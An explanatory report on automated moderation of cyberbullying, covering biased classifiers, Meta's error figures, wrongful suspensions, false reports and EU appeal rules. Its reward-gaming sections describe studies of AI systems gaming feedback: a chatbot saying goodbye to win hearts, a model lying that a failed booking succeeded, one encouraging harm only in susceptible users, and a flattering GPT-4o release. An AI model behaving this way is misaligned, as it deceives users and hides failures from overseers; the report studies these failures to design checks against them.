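Reclaimed slurs are insults that members of the insulted group use among themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model moderators on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the relevant community. The models' agreement with the majority of these annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance. For a slur that Black communities have reclaimed, almost every model did worse than chance.

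One moderator, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, partly because it was built for a different task, moderating conversations with chatbots. Most of the eight models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Chance and Chang also tried adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. This brought four models closer to the annotators' judgments and made two worse. Telling ShieldGemma that reclaimed language is allowed lowered its average violation score by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. As a result, the model stopped flagging many harmless posts but became more likely to miss real abuse.

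Both studies concern hate speech in single messages. The closest measurement for bullying is still the test by Lu and colleagues on teenagers' private messages, which had a false positive rate of about 1.5%.

### Mistakes that leave no evidence

When an agent wrongly removes a post, it also loses evidence that could correct the mistake. A friend may answer a teasing comment with a joke, which suggests that the comment was harmless, but if the platform removes the comment, nobody answers. If the reward is based on the number of later hostile messages, the agent then gets the same reward as it would for a removal that stopped a real bully.

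An agent that is too strict is harder to correct than one that is too lenient, because it gets no new evidence from the posts it removes. Suppose that one in five uses of each expression in some group is hostile, and that the agent starts removing an expression if at least three of the first five uses it sees are hostile. By chance, this will happen to about 6% of these expressions. The agent then removes every later use and keeps its wrong estimate. If the estimate had been too low instead, the posts would have stayed up and their outcomes would have corrected the estimate.

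Retraining can make the problem worse. If engineers save removed posts as examples of bullying without having anyone check them, the next model learns to make the same mistakes.

An agent can also compound its mistakes by counting past flags as evidence against a user. Suppose the rates in the opening example apply to accounts, so that an account with one flag has a 31% probability of bullying. If the agent treats a second flag as independent evidence, the probability rises to 98%, far above the 81% at which suspension became the best action in the earlier table. But if the same harmless habit caused both flags, the second adds no information and the probability is still 31%. An agent should therefore not treat repeated flags as repeated offences unless someone has confirmed at least some of them.

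The reward can also be biased. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting people's preferences for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream white English, and often gave the African American Language texts lower scores. These reward models are for training chatbots, but a moderation agent whose reward depends on a similar model could learn the same bias, even if its other training data were fair.

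### When one group bears most of the errors

An overall limit on mistakes can hide serious harm to a small group, such as the "power users" mentioned earlier. Suppose the limit is a false positive rate of 1%, and a small group writes 2% of the harmless messages in the opening example.

| | Harmless messages | Wrong flags | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 19,900 | 5,970 | 30% |
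| Everyone else | 975,100 | 3,980 | 0.4% |
| Total | 995,000 | 9,950 | 1% |

The group receives 60% of the wrong flags, although the total is exactly on budget. An agent can produce this result without any information about who belongs to the group. If the recogniser overestimates the probability of bullying for speakers of a dialect, acting against them appears to protect many targets and harm few innocent people, so the agent uses much of its budget on them.

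Researchers often don't check for this. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) describes a review of 56 studies of hate speech detection, of which only 36% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

### Meta's figures on mistakes and bullying

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would focus automatic detection on illegal and severe violations and rely more on user reports for the rest. It had been removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large-scale spam. Meta said it would continue to hide bullying from teenagers without waiting for a report.

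The table combines this estimate with Meta's later reports. The figures for mistakes are worldwide unless it says otherwise.

| Period | Mistakes | Bullying and harassment on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes cut by half | 0.07–0.08% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | Higher, largely because of changes in how reviewers label samples |
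| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady, except that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives | No notable change |
| End of June 2026 | About 9% of removals on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | No notable change |

The digital rights group SMEX argues that mistakes dropped early on because Meta was looking for fewer violations. This is plausible, since mistakes halve if removals halve and precision stays the same, and EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that total removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, fell by as much as 50%. Judging by the later figures, precision seems to have improved too, but this is uncertain because Meta's first estimate was so rough.

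Removing fewer posts to raise precision can leave more harmful posts up. Suppose a platform goes from 100 removals with 85% precision to 50 removals with 90% precision. Mistaken removals fall from 15 to 5 and correct removals from 85 to 45, so the platform spares ten innocent users but leaves up 40 harmful posts that it would previously have removed. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight the platform gives to protecting innocent users compared with removing harmful posts.

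Meta's precision of about 91% is compatible with the 31% in the opening example because Meta's figure covers all kinds of violations, many of them easier to recognise than bullying, and Meta can leave up anything it is unsure about. The published average does not give the precision for bullying. Meta publishes how many bullying removals users appeal and how many it reverses, but these counts miss most people who accept a wrong decision or don't know how to challenge it.

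The bullying figures leave out cases that need context. They are also averages, so they can hide a large increase for a few people. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a report on comments aimed at US lawmakers. After Meta eased its enforcement, comments that the report classed as bullying or personal harassment rose from 15,700 to 39,900. The report attributes the increase to Meta's decision, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out growing political hostility as the cause. The finding also may not apply to teenagers, who get far less abuse from strangers than lawmakers do. Still, the report shows that a stable overall rate is weak evidence that the people who receive the most abuse are no worse off.

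### Wrongful suspensions in 2025 and 2026

Meta's precision figures refer to posts, but losing an account is a much heavier penalty than losing a post. In 2025, more than 500 people contacted the BBC about losing Instagram or Facebook accounts, according to its article *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Many said that Meta had wrongly accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one. One former teacher lost his Instagram account in May, and the BBC understands that a human moderator confirmed the ban in June. Meta apologized and restored the account in July, then banned him again.

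By July 2026, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition for human review of appeals and more information about bans, according to *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a New York Times investigation. In one case, Meta accused an English teacher with almost a million followers of fraud and rejected her appeal. Meta said its older AI tools, not the new ones, had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about.

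According to Meta, the newer tools make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. If reviewers made mistakes in 10% of cases, the new rate would be 8.7%. A 15% increase in the number of decisions would bring the total number of errors back to about its earlier level. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that language models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June 2026.

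That October, Meta's automated systems wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. In Germany, Ströbele Romero (2026) writes in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that unexplained suspensions often hit queer and progressive accounts, which has led critics to accuse Meta of censorship. The accusation is hard to assess without error rates for different groups, because a biased policy, a recogniser that misreads certain vocabulary, or malicious reports by opponents could each produce the same pattern.

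These cases show that serious mistakes happen and can go uncorrected even after human review. They don't show how common such mistakes are, because people who lose an account unfairly have a strong reason to come forward, and some who complain did break the rules. Few of the cases involve bullying. They are relevant here mainly because they show how an automated system that can close accounts may harm an innocent person.

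### Limits for each group

If a platform sets separate error budgets for small groups, as suggested earlier, it must first decide which error rate to limit. Suppose the recogniser has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate in two communities, but 0.5% of messages are bullying in one and 2% in the other. An innocent user faces the same risk of being wrongly flagged in both, but precision is 31% in the first and 65% in the second. Limiting the false positive rate makes more sense than requiring equal precision because it directly limits the risk to innocent users.

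The platform also needs enough data to check whether a limit is met. If reviewers check 300 harmless messages from a group and find no wrong flags, the platform can be about 95% confident that the group's true rate of wrong flags is below 1%. With 50 messages, it could only conclude that the rate is below about 6%.

A platform that simply ranks its languages by measured error rate will also find one that looks neglected, even if the true error rates are all equal. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a system had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, tests with 100 cases per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results. With 400 cases per language, the gap would be 4.6 points.

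Platforms don't need to record anyone's ethnicity to run such tests. They can compare error rates by language or dialect, or have speakers of a dialect write harmless and harmful test messages. But raising the threshold for a dialect that the recogniser often misclassifies also reduces protection for its speakers, who may receive bullying in the same dialect. Each group therefore needs limits on both missed bullying and wrongful flags.

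### Reviewing removed and untouched posts

If a platform stores removed posts, the random reviews suggested earlier can supply some of the evidence the agent can't collect after removing them. By reading 1,000 of the 14,450 flagged messages in the opening example, reviewers can estimate the 31% precision to within about three percentage points.

Finding missed bullying takes much more work. The other 985,550 messages contain only 500 missed cases, so a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one about 40% of the time. Reviewers can find more by reading a larger share of the messages with middling scores. They can then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as in the estimates from past logs. They should also read some messages with very low scores, because "Saved you a seat!" would probably score that low.

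Reviewers still can't see how the recipient would have reacted to a removed message. For mild cases, the platform could hide the message behind a notice and let the recipient open it and say whether it was welcome. It could also leave up a small random share of the posts the agent would remove, but only after a person has confirmed that they contain nothing dangerous.

### Acting cautiously when unsure

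The earlier table of invented losses can also help decide which doubtful cases the agent should refer to a human moderator. For an account with a 0.7 probability of bullying, the best automatic action is a restriction, with an expected loss of 4.4. A reviewer who always found out the truth would suspend only the bullies, reducing the expected loss to 0.7. The review therefore reduces the expected loss by 3.7 units, before counting the reviewer's time and the delay. The reduction is only 0.18 units at a probability of 0.02 and 0.4 units at 0.98.

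Referral works only if the agent's uncertainty estimates are realistic. A model that labels every reclaimed slur as abuse with full confidence will never refer one. The choice of reviewer also matters. If a second reviewer in the opening example confirms 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones, precision rises from 31% to 80% and recall falls from 90% to 81%. If the second reviewer is a similar language model, it may confirm most of the same mistakes, and precision would barely change.

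While a case is waiting, the platform should prefer actions it can undo. Hiding the canteen clip so that nobody can open it protects Lena as well as deleting it would, and a reviewer can restore the clip if the flag was wrong. Similarly, the platform can block an account from commenting without deleting its owner's photographs. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* reports that a woman lost two decades of memories when her account was wrongly closed.

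Reversing a wrongful block doesn't undo all of its effects. No Kings got its account back the same day, but only after missing part of the event it was organising. According to Wallace, Meta told Brazil's electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. A teenager who loses contact with her friends also needs a fast review, but she has no court to demand one for her.

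### Training a detector to be less biased

Reinforcement learning can also reduce bias. In *Mitigating Bias in Session-based Cyberbullying Detection*, Cheng, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2021) found that detectors trained on whole sessions were more likely to classify a session as bullying if it contained words such as "gay" or "black". They used reinforcement learning to correct this. Their method works with different kinds of detectors and needs no new labels, only a list of sensitive words. In their tests, it reduced the bias and improved detection.

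This is a better use of reinforcement learning than simply predicting known labels. A group's false positive rate depends on many finished verdicts, and a tiny change in the model usually changes none of them, so ordinary training gets no direction from it. Reinforcement learning needs only a number to maximise. An invented reward for this purpose would be

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \beta\,\big|F_{\text{term}} - F_{\text{all}}\big|$$

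where $F_{\text{term}}$ is the false positive rate for sessions that contain a sensitive word, $F_{\text{all}}$ is the rate for all sessions, and $\beta$ is the weight on the difference. If the rates are 12% and 4% and $\beta = 2$, the penalty is 0.16, so the model gains more from removing the difference than from ten extra percentage points of accuracy.

A detector could also reduce this penalty by ignoring the sensitive words, but it would then miss some homophobic or racist bullying. The reward therefore needs a similar penalty for missed cases.

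Cheng and colleagues' work is among the few to apply reinforcement learning directly to cyberbullying. But it predates today's language models, and a list of words can't correct a bias against a dialect's grammar or a group's style of joking. Reinforcement learning may also be unnecessary. *ID-XCB*, a later method, reduces detectors' reliance on swear words through adversarial training, which penalises a model for depending on an unwanted signal. It also uses further fine-tuning and explicit limits on bias. A platform should compare the two approaches on its own conversations, including some in which the target is the one who swears.

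## How agents and users game the reward

Reward gaming means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. A detector does this when it avoids a fairness penalty by ignoring sensitive words. Another example appears in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, where the model's explanations shrank to almost nothing. Gaming requires no intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever earns more reward, including behaviour the designers never thought of. Users can also exploit the gap between a reward and its purpose, for instance by filing false reports.

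### When a proxy can be gamed

Suppose the targets on a network receive 1,000 bullying messages a week and report 40% of them. The agent is rewarded for fewer reports. Policy A cuts bullying messages to 700, which gives 280 reports. Policy B leaves all 1,000 messages but discourages targets from reporting, so they report only 20%, which gives 200 reports. Training favors B because it earns a higher reward, although targets receive 300 more bullying messages than under A.

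The agent can end up with B even without an action called "discourage targets". It might learn to warn bullies immediately after each report. Jonas would then guess that Lena had complained and retaliate, and she would eventually stop reporting him. The agent's data would show only that quick warnings led to fewer reports.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. If $J(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$, a proxy can be gamed when there are two policies $A$ and $B$ such that

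$$J_{\text{proxy}}(B) > J_{\text{proxy}}(A) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(B) < J_{\text{true}}(A)$$

In the example, −200 is greater than −280, and −1,000 is less than −700.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost no proxy is safe if the agent can choose among all possible policies, including random ones. The proxy would have to rank every policy exactly as the true goal does, unless one of the two rates all policies as equally good. This is because an agent can mix policies. For example, it could use a perfect response, one that ends the bullying, in a random 40% of cases and follow the existing rules in the rest. Targets would then receive 600 bullying messages and file 240 reports. B would still score better on the report count, with 200 reports, although the mixture prevents 400 messages and B prevents none.

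If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, some imperfect proxies are safe, though a particular one may not be. With five approved policies, there are only ten pairs to compare. But to compare them, the platform needs a measurement of the true harm under each policy, which it lacked when it chose a proxy.

The definition is strict because it counts pairs of policies the agent may never discover. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a flawed proxy led to gaming in five of nine settings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a proxy can be gamed isn't enough to tell whether the agent's final policy is harmful.

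Under the more practical threshold in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), an agent trained on the proxy is reward hacking if it does worse on the true goal than a base policy, such as the platform's existing rules. Policy B is a borderline case because bullying stays at 1,000 messages. If bullies notice that fewer people report them and send 1,100, B becomes worse than the existing rules, even though it produces only 220 reports.

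A proxy can also track the true goal closely until an agent starts to optimise it. As long as targets report 40% of bullying messages every week, the number of reports rises and falls in proportion to the bullying. This stops being true once the agent finds an action that changes that percentage.

The reporting rate also differs between groups. *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) cites research in which Black women often avoided reporting harassment because they expected no benefit. If one group reports 40% of bullying messages and another reports 10%, preventing 100 messages in each group reduces reports by 40 in the first and 10 in the second. The agent then earns four times as much reward for protecting people who already trust the platform.

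Platforms can discourage reports without any learning agent. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram lacked simple ways to report illegal content, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The American Society of International Law says the Commission objected to unnecessary steps and to deceptive designs that may discourage users from reporting. Nobody has shown that an algorithm produced these designs, but an agent that was rewarded for fewer reports and could adjust the reporting form would earn more reward by making it longer.

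### The same problem with other proxies

Suppose a classifier detects 80% of open insults but only 10% of coded ones, and bullies send 900 open insults and 100 coded ones. It flags 730 messages. An agent then punishes open insults until bullies send 300 of them and 700 coded ones. The classifier now flags 310 messages, so the agent's score improves by 58% even though bullies still send 1,000 messages.

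Counting active days protects popular bullies. If the platform suspends Jonas for a week and each of the eleven classmates uses the app one day less, it loses 18 active days: seven from Jonas and eleven from the classmates. If Lena leaves for good, it loses seven a week. An agent that counts active days for two weeks, as Meta's scraping trials did, therefore gets a higher reward if Lena leaves, because that loses only 14 days. Her absence becomes the larger loss in the third week, when the total reaches 21.

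A low number of successful appeals can mean that users have given up on appealing. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts a month, users appeal 10% of these removals, and half of the appeals succeed. That makes 50 successful appeals a month. Halving the mistakes would reduce the number to 25, but a form so tedious that users appeal only 2% of the removals would reduce it to 10.

Independent reviews show that platforms' decisions can be wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body that reviews disputes brought by users, overturned 17 of the 40 removals for harassment or bullying that it reviewed in the twelve months covered by its *Transparency Report* (2026). Users chose which cases to dispute, so this 43% rate does not estimate the platforms' overall error rate.

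| Proxy | Sign of gaming | Countermeasure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Reports fall, but a survey finds as much bullying as before | Correct the count for the share of bullying that targets report | Targets who have left don't answer |
| Classifier scores | Scores fall, but targets keep muting the same people | Review random conversations, including low-scoring ones | Reviewers may not understand the code |
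| Days active | Popular users get milder penalties for the same behaviour | Count only the days that wrongly punished users lose | Someone has to establish who was innocent |
| Successful appeals | Appeals fall, but reviewers find as many wrongful removals | Estimate mistakes from a random sample of removals | Reviewers may repeat the system's mistakes |

In the report example, the correction gives the true number of messages, which is 700 when 280 reports come in at a reporting rate of 40% and 1,000 when 200 come in at 20%. With answers from 200 targets, the platform could measure a 40% reporting rate to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to distinguish it from 20%. If one user in ten has been a target, the platform needs about 2,000 answers from randomly chosen users to reach 200 targets. It can't survey only people who have filed reports, because that would leave out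 everyone the agent had discouraged from reporting.

Reading random messages takes much more work. If the 1,000 bullying messages make up 0.5% of all messages, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 messages under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 700.

### Changing users instead of serving them

Policy B earns its reward by changing what targets do. Nobody seems to have tested whether a moderation agent would learn to do this, but there is evidence from chatbots trained on their users' reactions.

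In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues rewarded Meta's chatbot for replies that were likely to receive a heart from the user. They first trained a model to predict hearts. Across ten chatbot versions that had not been trained to earn hearts, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. They then compared three versions of the chatbot in a randomized trial, with at least a million prompts each.

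| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to users who had shown no sign of leaving. The correlation of 0.95 did not rule this out, because it came from chatbots that had not been optimised for hearts.

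This is good evidence that gaming can happen with real users, but the chatbot mostly changed its own tone. The evidence for manipulation comes from simulations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes small language models trained on feedback from simulated users. One model had to book tickets with a tool that failed. It learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they gave worse feedback when it mentioned the error. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

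In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users approved of harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them from their background, encouraged their harmful behaviour and treated everyone else normally. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. The study used older models and simulated users, so it can't establish how often this happens in practice, but it does show that an average over all users can hide such behaviour.

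A moderation agent could learn something similar if its reward depended on targets marking their cases as resolved. Some targets would accept a comforting message, while others would insist on action against the bully. The agent could learn to act only for those who insist and send the others a message. Lena, who may have told nobody at home, could easily be among those who get only the message. The platform could detect this by checking separately, for people who received only a message, whether hostile contact continues after the case is marked as resolved.

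*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, compared with what would have happened under a reference policy. For moderation, a platform could limit changes in the reporting rate, for example by allowing the agent to lower it by at most two percentage points in a month and five in total. This would forbid Policy B, which lowers the rate by 20 points.

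The limit should cover targets' willingness to report or appeal, but not bullies' behaviour, which the system is meant to change. The agent's effect on reporting is hard to isolate because reporting also changes with school holidays and publicity, so the platform would need a comparison group of communities without the agent.

### False reports

Meta defines "mass reporting" as coordinated attempts to get an account or post wrongly removed. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network of people in Vietnam who filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against critics of the government, mainly through authentic and duplicate accounts. In Bolivia, networks linked to the government combined fake accounts with mass reporting against opposition figures, according to JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023).

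More recent attacks have triggered automatic suspensions. MFRR's *Serbia* (2026), a statement by a coalition of press freedom groups, lists at least twelve attacks on Instagram accounts of Serbian media and journalists in January 2026. Two photojournalists lost their accounts after dozens of fake profiles reported them. Other attackers sent thousands of fake followers to an account, and Meta's systems suspended it for unusual activity. At one point a third of the followers of the news site Nova.rs were based in India, according to the Serbian digital rights group SHARE Foundation. Meta restored all the accounts after their owners contacted its support team directly.

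A bully who wants to turn the system against Lena could file false reports, but could just as easily buy fake followers for her. A platform can prevent this particular attack by removing or freezing the new followers without penalizing her account.

Attackers can also use false copyright complaints to silence people. Citizen Lab's *Inside the Fake Copyright Racket Silencing News Outlets* (2026) quotes a researcher who calls false copyright reports "virtually invisible" and notes that the accused person has to disprove them. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists’ pages through false copyright claims* (2026) describes a coordinated campaign of such reports against people documenting an uprising. Better checks on bullying reports may therefore push attackers towards other complaint forms.

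Most of these cases involve politics. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) cites research on cases closer to bullying, in which people used reporting campaigns to harass sex workers and LGBTQ+ users.

A school class could do the same on a small scale. Suppose Lena's eleven classmates all report her for telling them to shut up. The agent starts with a 1% probability that she is a bully, and each report is three times as likely if she is a bully as if she isn't. If the agent treats the reports as independent, the probability rises to more than 99.9%. But if the classmates agreed on the plan in a group chat, the eleven reports contain about as much information as one, and the probability should be about 3%.

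The classmates could also influence what the agent learns. Suppose restricting Jonas prevents four reports a week from Lena, but his friends respond with twelve false reports against her. An agent rewarded for fewer reports loses a net eight units of reward by protecting Lena and becomes less likely to protect the next target.

Typical signs of coordinated reporting are a sudden burst of reports, reporters who have had no earlier contact with the accused person, and accounts that repeatedly report the same people together. The platform can count such a group as a single reporter. But forty classmates who have just seen the canteen clip might also rightly report it within an hour.

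Discounting all user reports would be a mistake. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found a correlation of about 0.9 on Yahoo Answers between the number of reports against a user and the number that human inspectors confirmed. The study is old, and Yahoo Answers was a different kind of site from a social network, but the correlation suggests that most reports there were honest.

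Some users surveyed in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) wanted platforms to verify that every report comes from a human. Such a check would help against Serbia's fake profiles, but not against Lena's classmates.

### Scoring the reporters

A platform can also give more weight to people whose earlier reports proved correct. Patient attackers can exploit this by reporting obvious spam until they have a good record. The way the platform decides which reports were correct is a less obvious problem.

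*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang et al., 2026) studied Community Notes, a system in which users of X add context to posts and rate each other's notes. In September 2022, X began basing the right to write notes on how often a user's ratings matched the final outcome. The share of raters whose views placed them in the minority fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and their usual leanings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters had apparently started rating notes as they expected the majority to. This is mainly a before-and-after comparison, so other developments may have contributed.

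One proposal is to weight people by how consistent their ratings are after adjusting for their usual leanings, so a reliable dissenter would keep her influence. It predicted ratings better than X's own method. However, its value for bullying reports is untested, and it might also benefit people who lie consistently.

Scoring users by how often reviewers agree with their reports can penalize people who are being bullied. A reviewer who sees only "Saved you a seat!" would reject the target's report, because the message looks friendly out of context, and the target's score would fall with each such report. Scores should therefore depend only on cases that reviewers judged with the full history, and a low score should never prevent anyone from reporting messages sent to them.

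### Coded language, new accounts and provocation

Bullies can also change their behaviour to avoid detection, just as some scrapers learned to get past Instagram's warning. In Twitter's trial of prompts, some users just disguised their swear words. There seem to be few good measurements of more elaborate codes in bullying, though Huang and colleagues describe how detection research has moved from open profanity towards sarcasm and other implicit abuse.

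One sign of coded language is that classifier scores fall while the same people keep writing to the same target, who keeps muting or blocking them. A good response is to let Lena explain the code when she reports it, and to treat the phrase as hostile only when Jonas or the eleven classmates send it to her. A false explanation would then do little damage, whereas banning the word "seat" would block many harmless messages. However, the group can invent a new code in a minute, and Lena has to explain each one.

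Using several accounts defeats any reward that counts messages by account. Suppose Jonas sends Lena ten hostile messages a week. During his suspension, he sends eight from a new account. Hostile messages from his old account fall by 100%, but Lena receives only 20% fewer. The Roblox trials suggest that this behavior is common.

Besides counting all the hostile contact a target receives, the platform should look for new accounts that approach her soon after a suspension and follow the same people as the suspended user. It can hold messages from these accounts until she accepts them. But some people have good reasons for a second account, such as hiding their sexuality from classmates. Siblings may also share a phone, so a matching device is weak evidence that two accounts belong to the same person.

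Bullies can provoke a target into breaking the rules so that the target looks like the offender. Jonas can keep posting comments that break no rule until Lena insults him, and then report her. Her record would probably show violations only in reply to the same few people, soon after they had contacted her. If a user has an open complaint against the person they insulted, the platform can require a moderator to read the whole exchange before it punishes that user. Bullies could abuse this protection by filing a complaint first, so it should delay the penalty only until the review and should not cover threats.

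### Checks outside the reward

Measures left out of training are the best way to detect gaming because the agent can't directly optimise them, but they help only if a bad result can stop a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release of a version of its GPT-4o chatbot that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. That version's training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

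A live trial before the release had good results, but OpenAI's live trials also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so this one was unlikely to reveal a problem with those ratings. Some expert testers felt that the chatbot's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

Outside measures for a moderation agent could be a survey of targets of bullying and a random human audit. Reviewers should choose the audit sample after the agent has acted. If the agent could tell which cases they would check, it might learn to behave well only in those.

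An outside measure, such as a survey, also becomes less reliable when engineers use it repeatedly to choose between versions. If they test twenty equally good versions and release the one with the best survey result, that result will be almost two standard errors too high on average, by luck alone. They should use the survey to reject bad versions, then survey new respondents about the version they choose.

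Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the policies available to an agent or how strongly it optimises the proxy. A platform can limit optimisation by giving the proxy a lower weight, ending training early or keeping the agent close to the existing rules. This often helps because the true reward may rise at first and collapse only later, while the proxy keeps improving. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, hearts increased about a third as much with the lower weight as with the higher one. There was no visible gaming with the lower weight, although the share of replies containing "bye" still almost tripled.

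The right limit depends on when the true reward starts to fall, which a platform can't tell from the proxy. It could compare reports with the survey after each round of training, and stop training when reports keep falling but targets no longer say they are better off. The limit also gives up some real improvement, and it doesn't protect against classmates who file false reports.

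## Notice, appeal and responsibility for automated decisions

Suppose the plan by Lena's eleven classmates works. They all report her for calling them disgusting, and the agent suspends her account for 14 days. She wants to know which rule she broke, why the penalty is two weeks and who can change it. If a written rule said that three insults in a month lead to a two-week suspension, she could count the insults herself, but a learned policy gives her no such rule to check.

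### Why a learned policy is harder to answer for

Appeals are harder to review when the policy keeps changing. PRO, Meta's anti-scraping system, retrains its models and resets its weights every day. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users at least six months to complain about a decision. A platform that retrained as often as PRO would replace its policy about 180 times in that period, so a reviewer who reran Lena's case might get a different answer without any new facts.

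Exploration can also lead to different penalties for identical cases. With the invented losses used earlier, an account with a 0.79 probability of bullying has an expected loss of 4.58 under a restriction and 4.99 under a suspension. An agent that explores by Thompson sampling will usually restrict such accounts but sometimes suspend one. Two pupils with the same record could then get different penalties because of a random draw, which is a poor justification for the harsher one. The platform could forbid the agent to explore penalties harsher than the one it currently estimates to be best. The agent would then learn more slowly when a harsher penalty works better than expected.

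The reasons for a decision are also hard to explain. Telling Lena that the agent suspended her because suspension had the lowest expected loss is accurate but doesn't help her. A language model could write a more readable explanation, but it might be convincing without reflecting what determined the decision. It is safer for engineers to rerun the same version of the policy with one fact changed. For example, the agent might put the probability that Lena is a bully at 0.84 with all eleven reports and at 0.30 with only one.

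| Action | Expected loss, eleven reports | Expected loss, one report |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 8.4 | 3.0 |
| Warning | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Restriction | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Suspension | 4.0 | 14.3 |

If there had been only one report, the agent would have warned her. The platform can therefore truthfully tell her that the number of reports made the difference, and a reviewer knows to check whether the reporters acted together. The test is less informative when any one of several facts would have been enough for a suspension, because changing just one of them makes no difference.

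Responsibility is also split within the company. One team chose the weight on wrongful punishment, another trained the recogniser, and a manager approved suspension as an option for fifteen-year-olds, so each can blame the others. Under European law the company owes Lena an answer whatever its internal arrangements, but someone inside it also needs the power to fix the problem. It would be sensible to name one person for each penalty the agent can impose. That person would approve the penalty's use, receive the figures on wrongful cases, and be able to withdraw it the same day.

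### Legal duties in December 2026

The Digital Services Act, listed as in force in the EU's legal database, has the most detailed rules on notices and appeals. A platform's terms must explain in clear language how it moderates, including its use of algorithms and human review. If the service is aimed mainly at minors, the explanation must be one they can understand. When a platform suspends someone for illegal content or a breach of its terms, it must send them a statement of reasons.

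The user can then complain free of charge. If the complaint shows that the penalty was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. The platform can't decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions. So a program may suspend Lena by itself, but rejecting her complaint requires human supervision. The Act doesn't specify how long the supervising employee must spend on the case.

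If Lena loses, she can take the dispute to a certified outside body or go to court. The outside body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision doesn't bind the platform. People who reported something and disagree with the result can use the same routes, so Lena could also complain if the platform took no action against Jonas.

Platforms must publish the number of complaints, the median time to decide them, how often they reversed a decision, and error indicators for their automated tools. They also send their statements of reasons to a public database. Companies with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover of at most €10 million are generally exempt from the rules on complaints, out-of-court dispute settlement and reporting.

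Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. European data protection authorities have said that a token sign-off by an employee doesn't count as human involvement.

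It is debatable whether losing an account for two weeks is significant enough. The argument that it is becomes stronger for a teenager whose friends organise everything on that platform. A recital to the GDPR also says that such decisions should not concern a child, but recitals guide interpretation and don't create duties.

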